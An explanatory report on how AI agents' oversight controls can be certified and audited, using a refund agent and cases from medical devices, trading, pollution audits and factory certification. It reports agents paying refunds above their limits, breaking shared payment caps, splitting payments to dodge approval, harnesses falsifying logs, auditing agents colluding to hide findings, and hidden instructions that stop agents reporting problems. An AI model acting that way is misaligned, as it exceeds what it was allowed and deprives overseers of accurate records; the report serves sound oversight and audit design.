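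The Virginia General Assembly has so far ordered a study. Its *Chapter 426* asked a legislative commission to consider whether the state should have a framework for verification organisations and, if so, whether licensing them was feasible, and to report by 1 November 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a section on audits by such organisations but has no legal force.

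Laws that require an independent audit tend to have a narrow subject. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. This can reveal discrimination, but it doesn't test whether recruiters review the tool's rankings before accepting them. California legislators were also considering two bills that would require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Each had passed one chamber, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026).

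### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable ones:

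- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Under the accord, the outside assessor judges whether controls are working, which is more demanding than checking whether a company has written them down. But the accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

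*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. Each company has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to hold the first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

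These dates mean a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. If the auditor then helps write them, it will later judge its own advice, which ISO's rules forbid certifiers from doing. If the company writes them alone, the auditor may only be able to report that the company meets its own criteria, even if those criteria are low.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications and accreditation. She runs Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited, and these requirements would probably bring it business, so her recommendations warrant more caution than her criticism. Mascellino's summary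 of the accord also contains no criteria for choosing an auditor, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover both an accounting firm that has never attacked a model and a research group that has never audited a company.

The accord applies to the companies that build frontier models. If the refund agent runs on one of these models, an outside auditor may eventually check whether the model developer's controls work, but that audit would not check whether the vendor's payment limit works.

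### Why Britain did not begin with certification

The British government considered who is fit to assess AI before deciding whether to require assessments. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology predicted that the country's AI assurance market could grow from about £1 billion to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. But the department considered it too early to certify assessors or assessments, because the field lacked settled standards and methods to certify them against.

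The roadmap started with the assessors themselves. A group of professional bodies, firms and researchers was to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a description of the skills an assessor needs, which could later become the basis for professional certification. The drawback of starting there is that buyers have to judge assessors for themselves in the meantime. The roadmap also covered assessors' access to information about the systems they examine, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

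The roadmap did not create a duty to hire an outside assessor. The official website now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

### Medical devices: approval before sale

In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a medical AI system of any significant risk may go on sale. It reviews the manufacturer's evidence, which for a new kind of system can include a clinical trial. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. IDx-DR gives its result without a clinician interpreting the image, but it isn't an agent because it does not plan or use tools.

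The evidence came from 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. According to the FDA, the system correctly identified patients with more than mild disease 87.4% of the time and patients without it 89.5% of the time. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a few hours of training, so the trial tested the software together with the people who would operate it. None of the agent certifications described so far requires such a test.

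The FDA also looks at users separately when a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm. Its guidance recommends that manufacturers observe at least 15 people from each main group of users as they perform the critical tasks. For the refund agent, an equivalent would be to watch 15 employees handle a queue that includes requests they should reject. A test with 15 people is likely to reveal only common errors. If one employee in ten would make a particular mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. If one in a hundred would make it, the chance is about 14%.

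After approval, the manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. AI developers want to update their models often, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the possible effects on patients. The maker of an eye-screening system could plan to support a second camera and state how accurate the system has to be with it. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another review. A change outside the plan needs to go to the FDA for review. A refund vendor could similarly agree in advance on a set of trials that every replacement model must pass.

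In the EU, medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, including clinical evidence, and audits the company at least once a year. It must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples, a practice the EU strengthened after the breast-implant scandal. The manufacturer has to report planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment. The notified body will also check compliance with the AI Act, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to leave AI in medical devices mainly to the medical-device rules.

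### Trading algorithms: strict tests without an outside assessor

For decades, share-trading algorithms have read prices, decided what to buy or sell and sent the orders without approval for each step, often within a fraction of a second. The EU's detailed rules for them, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have applied since 2018 and are unusually specific about oversight.

A firm must have limits that block orders above a certain price or size, and a "kill" function that can cancel all of its outstanding orders at once. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and one of the monitors must be independent of the trader in charge. Alerts must reach the monitors within five seconds of the triggering event. An assessor could test each of these requirements, and several would suit the refund agent with little rewording.

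The firm does most of the assessing itself. Every year its risk-management staff write a validation report on its algorithms, controls and monitoring. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also stress-test its systems, for example with twice its highest message volume from the previous six months. The supervisor can ask for the records, but the firm does not need its approval before using an algorithm. After a substantial update, the firm must test the algorithm again, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release.

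American brokers have worked under a similar principle since 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker with direct access to a stock exchange to set automatic limits on its orders and review them every year, and the broker's chief executive must certify that the limits comply with the rule. This arrangement failed at Knight Capital, a large broker, in 2012. In July, a technician installing new trading code on Knight's eight servers missed one of them. On 1 August, an old function on that server began to send orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost over $460 million.

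The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure for a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. An outside auditor who visited once a year would probably have missed the problem too, since Knight had begun installing the code only five days earlier. Testing all eight servers after the change could have revealed the problem before the first order went out.

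## Which oversight failures can documents reveal, and which can they not?

Whether documents can reveal an oversight failure depends mainly on what the assessor is trying to establish about the control. An assessor who read Knight Capital's procedures could have noticed that they did not require a second technician to check the first one's work, but could not have learned from them that the first technician had missed a server.

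### Four claims about a control

A retailer that promises "employees approve all refunds above $200" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for the $200 rule | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retailer designed the control | The refund policy and the risk assessment behind it | Nobody built the approval queue |
| The control exists | The payment system's settings, or a trial request for $250 | Someone switched the queue off for a week in August |
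| It operated over a period | Complete records of payments and approvals for that period | Employees approved requests without reading them |
| It works when needed | A trial in which employees receive requests they should reject | Real wrongful requests may be harder to spot |

A SOC 2 Type 2 report addresses the third claim, but the approvals the auditor sampled don't show whether the employees would have rejected a wrongful request.

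A documented control may not work in practice. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a customer asks a support agent for a refund above its $500 limit. The agent should pass the request to someone senior without paying. When the limit appeared only in the agent's instructions, the agent behaved correctly in 3 of 60 trials and paid a refund in 54. An assessor reading those instructions would have found a clear rule. When the software platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through, although the record mentions only one attempt that ran into the limit. In nine of those trials, the agent paid a $500 partial refund that the customer had not accepted, when it should have escalated the request.

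Most public claims about agents are too vague to confirm or refute. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes specifying four details before anyone examines the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The retailer's promise could become "Every refund above $200 that the agent paid in March had prior approval from a signed-in employee, for that amount and that recipient." To check this, the assessor would need the agent's log, the approval system's log and the payment processor's statement.

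The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One $250 payment without a matching approval contradicts the claim for the whole month, provided the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the assessor also needs evidence that no payment is missing from the records. The agent's configuration alone leaves the claim undecidable, because it shows only what the agent could do in March.

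### Failures that documents reveal

Documents are good for finding missing controls. If the retailer has no approval rule, the assessor will find no threshold in the refund policy, the agent's instructions or the payment settings. A retailer with such a rule would have good reason to produce it, so its absence from all three is strong evidence that the rule doesn't exist.

A control without an owner is also easy to find. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that handled sensitive work in the legal department of a large aerospace company, built by staff with no engineering training. When someone asked how the company would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody could answer. An assessor could find the same gap at the retailer by looking up who owns the approval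 desk and checking that name against the current staff list.

Levy and Berger also built a prototype auditor, a chatbot that reviews an agent's description and configuration. It treated a missing owner as a confirmed finding and judged the agent not ready for use. When it had no access to a private configuration, it reported the matter as "not externally verifiable". Levy and Berger tested it on only six scenarios, which they wrote themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how many real problems it would find. The distinction between confirmed and unverifiable findings is still useful, because a customer learns more from being told that something is unknown than from a pass based on the vendor's description.

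An assessor who asks for the refund log from a particular night will find out if nobody kept it. A missing log does not prove that the agent paid refunds without approval that night. Zhao recommends reporting the missing log as a separate record-keeping failure and treating the verdict on that night's payments as undecidable.

### Approvals given in seconds

Suppose an employee approves 400 requests a day, each within three seconds. The log looks complete, but as Zhao points out, no approval record shows what the approver understood.

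According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, told NIST that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, because users who get used to confirmation prompts start to approve them without scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any visible failure. A year without incidents may therefore mean only that the agent sent reviewers few bad requests.

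Better records would help reveal oversight failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers who disagree with the agent less often over time, and reviewers who stop asking for more information. To measure review time, the retailer's software has to record both when the employee opened a request and when they decided. These signals are ambiguous, since some requests deserve quick approval and a falling rejection rate could mean that the agent has improved.

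Planted errors are a clearer test. The retailer could slip ten wrongful requests into the queue over a month. If an employee reads only half of all requests, the chance of catching all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. An employee who knows about the timer can leave each request open for a minute before clicking "approve".

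*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might include whether the reviewer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and a training certificate would satisfy that item. In an empirical test, reviewers would monitor a system for a set time, and testers would count the errors the reviewers detect and correct. Such a test requires expertise in running studies with human subjects, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff.

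Requiring approval for more payments could make review worse, even though it looks stricter on paper. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the software sent all 125 actions in the test set for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These figures come from an assumed fatigue curve, not measurements of people. Still, an assessor should not rate a policy that requires approval for every action above a selective one without knowing how many requests each reviewer handles.

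### Payments split to stay under the limit

If a customer asks for $400 and the agent pays two refunds of $200, neither goes to the approval desk. The approval log therefore has no trace of the problem, and an assessor can't find it by sampling the log, however large the sample. The assessor could find it by adding up payments by customer and order in the payment processor's ledger. Some of the totals will have innocent explanations, such as two returned items from one order, so each needs to be investigated before it counts as a finding.

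Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a similar failure. Five service agents, with roles such as billing and customer retention, dealt with the same customer one after another. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applied to the customer's total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, at least once with each of the ten AI models tested. They could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they checked less often and paid more. The researchers then changed the workflow and ran it 20 times with one of the models, and the total stayed under the cap every time.

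In the experiment, several agents broke a shared cap, so it does not measure how often a single agent would split a payment to avoid approval. But in either case, someone reading only one agent's payments would have seen nothing wrong, while the combined ledger shows the breach. At the retailer, an assessor could also test for splitting directly by asking the agent for $400 and pressing for an immediate answer.

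### Actions missing from the log

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, usually also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked such logs against a separate record of all traffic between the harness and the AI model. In 19 of 28 runs with SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, the log omitted tool calls that the model had made. The harness had refused those calls, so they were never carried out, but the log omitted the refusals too. A supervisor would want to know that the refund agent had tried to pay out $5,000, even if the harness refused.

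Protecting a log against later editing does not solve this problem. Dai and colleagues made another harness falsify its own log in 28 runs while adding a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later changes become visible. The chain passed its check every time because the entries were already false or incomplete when the harness wrote them. Human readers also missed most of the alterations in a test with 115 logs that the researchers had each altered in one place. Panels of three readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of these logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. In a later set of runs, comparison with the separate record exposed 64 of 66 alterations. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

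Zhao proves that reading the agent's log alone cannot establish that every payment had approval. Suppose the agent paid 40 refunds above $200 in March, all with approval. If it had also paid one without approval and not logged it, the log would be identical. Any method that relies only on the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries would also be the same.

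The retailer already has a second record, because its payment processor lists every refund that left the account. An assessor can compare the two to look for payments missing from the agent's log and log entries without a payment. The comparison will still miss anything that bypasses both records, such as store credit the agent issues through another system.

### A stop button that nobody has tried

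The retailer's manual may explain how the supervisor cuts the agent's access to the payment system, and a screenshot may show the button. These documents prove how the control was designed and perhaps that it exists. Suppose the vendor later gave the agent a second connection to the payment system, for use when the first is busy. The manual would still be accurate about where to click, but the button would cut only the original connection, and the agent could keep paying through the second.

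To find this out, someone has to press the button while refunds are in progress, time how long payments take to stop, and check what happens to unfinished ones. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, a stop should bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The refund agent's state would not be safe if the system had marked an order as refunded but the customer had received nothing.

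A live test interrupts real customers, so the retailer may prefer to test a copy of the system. The copy must have the same connections as the live agent, or the test could miss the fault it is meant to find. Levy and Berger recommend repeating their readiness checks on a schedule and after changes to models, permissions or tools, and the same timing would suit a stop test. An assessor would learn much more from a dated report of the last test, including the version tested, than from the manual.

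### Grading how independent an audit is

Several of these failures come to light only if someone other than the agent or its operator wrote the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander build this into a model that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. One is their four-step scale for who controls the auditor, from self-review (0) to outside appointment (3). The other two concern the technology and the evidence:

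| Grade | Components the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Tampering that the evidence would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | None, because the evidence is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Edits by the agent, but not by the operator or provider |
| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools | Edits by anyone after the system has signed and logged the record |
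| 3 | No shared AI component, or fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat | False records created before signing, as well as later edits |

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to check records, and these agents can share components with the ones they audit. A hidden instruction that fools the refund agent may well fool an auditing agent built on the same model. A person who repeats the check shares none of these components, though the same cases can still be difficult for both people and software.

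An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the agent's model to review the agent's own account of events, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

The model is applied to a procurement agent that matches invoices with orders and reports problems. In configuration A, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own work. In configuration B, the company's internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family repeat the matching, using logs that the provider controls. In configuration C, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program, and the records are signed, logged with an outside witness, and protected from the moment they are created. The table gives the probability that each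 audit finds and reports a fault that the procurement agent missed.

| Fault | A: grades 0, 0, 0 | B: grades 1, 0, 1 | C: grades 2, 3, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions in a supplier's note stop the agent reporting a problem | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with a changed payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
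| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate to hide a finding | No second agent | 0% | 77.3% |

### Where the 5.9% comes from

Under the model's assumptions, the procurement agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of all faults, and in configuration B, 90% of those misses have a shared cause, such as a blind spot in the AI model that both agents use. Out of 1,000 faults, the procurement agent misses 100. The auditing agent misses 90 of those for the shared reason and about 1% of the other ten through separate errors, so it catches about 9.9 of the 100.

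In symbols, let *p* = 0.10 be the miss rate and β = 0.90 the share of misses with a common cause. The chance of a shared miss is β*p* = 0.09. Each agent also has a separate miss rate *q*, which must bring its total to 10%:

0.09 + 0.91*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.011.

The chance that both agents miss a fault is 0.09 + 0.91*q*² ≈ 0.0901. Dividing this by 0.10, the chance that the procurement agent misses a fault, shows that the auditing agent also misses about 90.1% of the faults the procurement agent missed and catches the other 9.9%. Under the model's assumption that an internal team reports 60% of what the auditing agent catches, the team reports about 5.9% of the faults the procurement agent missed (0.6 × 9.9%).

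The auditor in configuration C also misses 10% of all faults, so it is no more accurate on average. But only 5% of its misses share a cause with the procurement agent's, so it catches 85.9% of the hidden-instruction faults that the agent missed. Under the model's assumption that the outside firm reports 90% of the faults caught, 77.3% of those the agent missed are reported. Most of the gap between 5.9% and 77.3% comes from whether the auditor makes the same mistakes as the agent.

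### How far to trust these numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these parameters and did not measure them on any real audit. When they vary the common-cause share between 0.80 and 0.95 and the reporting probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the fixed-rule program doesn't help with hidden instructions and the outside model shares as many blind spots with the agent as models from different vendors appear to share. Some evidence supports the assumption about shared blind spots. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent opinion as two judges would, but they were scoring text, so the result may not apply to audits.

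The zeros for configuration B follow from the assumption that a rewritten log or secret cooperation leaves nothing useful in records the provider controls, so they do not depend on those parameters. The model gives the same two zeros for a regulator-appointed auditor with fully independent technology if that auditor has only the provider's logs. The same auditor would find and report 85.9% of the hidden-instruction faults and all the duplicate invoices. In practice, a bank statement might reveal a rewritten log, but then the auditor would have better evidence than the model assumes.

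The model also omits the human auditors' ability to find faults. The 5.9% is what one auditing agent contributes when a team passes on its findings, so it does not describe an audit department whose staff repeat the checks themselves. The model also does not count false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would do very well in it.

The weakest-grade rule can also rank audits in the wrong order. An internal team with independent technology and the best evidence gets a grade of 1, yet in the model it finds at least 51.6% of every type of fault. An audit with a 2 on all three scales gets a higher grade but finds only 45.8% of the type of fault it is worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, not just the lowest.

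A record that nobody has tampered with can still be incomplete, and the evidence grade does not cover this because it concerns only who could have altered the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that collects and verifies public web records and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each. For 74 of them, the reading stopped exactly at its software's size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record was incomplete. The retailer could make the same mistake by giving an assessor a signed export of the refund log that stops at row 10,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask that each important record come with a statement of whether the reading finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why.

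### Are assessors asking for the wrong documents?

A defender of assessment based on documents could object that the payment ledger, the review times, the results of planted errors and the report of a stop test are all documents. On this view, reading is a sound method, but assessors have been reading policies and manuals when they should have demanded logs and test results.

For split payments and missing log entries, the objection is largely right. An assessor can find both without operating the agent, and a ledger covers the whole year rather than the single afternoon of a live trial. Standards could explicitly require such records. Zhao wants them to tie each approval to the exact details it covers and to name a second source of records, such as a payment gateway, for every type of consequential action. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a record can settle a factual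 question only if it identifies the kind of event and the relation that the answer depends on. "Approved, J. Smith, 10:02" is of little use unless it links to a particular payment and shows that Smith had the authority to approve it. The paper treats this as a minimum, not as proof of good oversight.

The objection is weaker for inattentive approvals and the untried stop button. A report on either exists only if somebody has already run a test, so requiring the report means requiring the test. However, an assessor who relies on the report depends on the tester's choices. The vendor may have pressed the stop button while the agent was idle, or tested approvers with ten requests so absurd that nobody could miss them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that a company can keep secure, accurate records of a control and still have designed or applied it wrongly.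 With modest effort, an assessor can reduce this dependence by repeating a few of the vendor's trials under harder conditions, such as pressing the button at the busiest hour.

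## How often have audits missed what they were meant to find?

Most of what the public knows about failed audits comes from scandals, which prove that an audit can fail but don't show how many others succeeded. Repeating an auditor's measurements can expose a careless auditor, just as repeating a company's trials can expose a careless tester. A group of economists repeated auditors' measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat, so their study is one of the few that can be used to calculate how often audits fail.

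### Pollution readings in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

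The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Even with these safeguards, the researchers inferred from the price of audits that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000.

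The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
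- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at a sample of these factories, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

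Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeated readings put the figure at 59%. Auditors rarely reported very low levels. They placed 73% of the particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeated readings fell. A factory that narrowly complies is less likely to attract the regulator's attention than one that fails.

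The results for all pollutants together show how much the reform changed:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | About 65% | About 14% |

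The last row is calculated from the others. Under the old system, 44% of readings actually exceeded the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant, so they hid about two-thirds (29/44) of the violations. This assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, they hid a larger share.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

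Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This estimate is influenced by a few very high readings, which the researchers had reasons to believe were genuine. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, even with an honest auditor.

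The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group that got only the other three changes.

Repeat visits deter auditors from inventing readings because each false reading adds to the risk of detection. If checkers repeat each reading independently with a probability of 20%, an auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance of escaping detection, while one who invents ten has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11%. A certification scheme for AI agents could use the same method by having a second tester repeat a random fifth of the trials.

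AI certification creates an incentive similar to the one in Gujarat, because the refund vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. The 65% figure doesn't apply to AI certification, though, because a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small environmental auditor, and a client can sue it. Repeat checks also require something measurable. A second tester can send the agent another $250 request and compare the results, but no instrument measures whether oversight is "appropriate".

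### A certified factory burns down

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, by the garment workers' advocacy group Clean Clothes Campaign, dates the factory's SA8000 certificate to 20 August, three weeks earlier. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions, including health and safety. The Italian firm RINA issued the certificate, and an accreditation body, SAAS, oversaw RINA's work under the standard.

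KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, stated in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained.

After the fire, survivors described locked exits and barred windows. Clean Clothes Campaign also cites a computer simulation of how irregularities in the building kept workers from escaping in time. In a defence published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA argues that the factory met the standard during the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. A manager can unlock a door for an auditor's visit and lock it again that evening, but it is harder to believe that window bars were installed or a staircase removed in those two months.

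Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018) reports that eight organisations filed a complaint alleging that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect safety and labour abuses at the Ali Enterprises factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that in 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire there as arson and sentenced two men to death, while the factory's owners received no sentence. The arson finding does not explain why so many people could not get out.

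If RINA is right, its auditors made no mistake, but customers still relied on a certificate that described conditions two months out of date. The complainants' account would mean that the auditors missed defects present during the audit. This is easier to imagine given the type of audit involved. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 certification as following an audit of policies, procedures and documentation. An unannounced evacuation drill would have tested the exits directly. An announced audit of the retailer's approval desk has the same weakness as the document audit.

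### PIP: implants that nobody had to open

In 2010, the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). EU law already required an outside assessment of such implants, and PIP had appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined, and PIP's staff hid signs of the industrial silicone before the visits.

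Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and later removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a proper review of the business records, together with unannounced audits and product tests, could have exposed PIP's fraud, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

An auditor could use business records to discover that a factory had substituted another material, without cutting open an implant. Suppose the factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show purchases of only 5 tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

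The German courts referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). According to the court's press release, the medical-device directive then in force placed no general obligation on a notified body to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence indicated that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

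The exception helps only if something raises suspicion. PIP's records might have done so, but TÜV Rheinland did not have to read them until it already had grounds for suspicion. A manufacturer that hid its fraud well enough could therefore keep the notified body from having to investigate further.

According to Palmer and Campbell's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect end users but left national courts to decide whether it is liable to them. Those courts disagreed. German courts had rejected such claims, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's later in 2017. A French commercial court had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. The scandal led to the EU's current rules on unannounced visits and sample tests.

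The refund vendor could do something similar to what PIP did by submitting an agent that runs on an expensive, careful model for certification, then selling customers a version that runs on a cheaper one. The bills from the vendor's model supplier would be the equivalent of the gel invoices. An assessor could check them against the model named on the certificate without access to the model itself.

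### Do certified firms perform better?

Certification may still be useful despite these cases. Several studies have found that certified firms are safer on average than uncertified ones. But well-run firms are more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of certification from differences that already existed between the firms.

Suppose certified factories have 10 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and uncertified ones have 15. If the certified factories had only 12 before they sought certification, while the others had 15 all along, then a gap of three already existed, and certification prevented at most two injuries a year per 1,000 workers.

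One way to deal with this is matching, which pairs each certified firm with an uncertified firm that was similar beforehand, for example in industry, size and past growth, and compares what happens next. David Levine and Michael Toffel did this in 2010 with nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a management-system standard for quality. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Even a small improvement in injuries is somewhat surprising, because ISO 9001 is not about safety.

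Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. If a firm hires an ambitious new director who both applies for the certificate and repairs the machines, the benefits of the repairs will appear to come from the certificate.

A later study by Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel used injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to examine OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for workplace safety. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification was itself followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses, compared with similar workplaces. This is the best evidence here in favour of management-system certificates, because the standard and the measured outcome both concern workplace safety.

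If careful companies are more likely to get certified, a certificate helps buyers find them, even if the audit itself changed nothing. But this signal weakens once every customer demands a certificate, because careless companies then have to get one too. If large buyers start to require ISO/IEC 42001 from every vendor of AI agents, the certificate will become less useful for identifying careful vendors.

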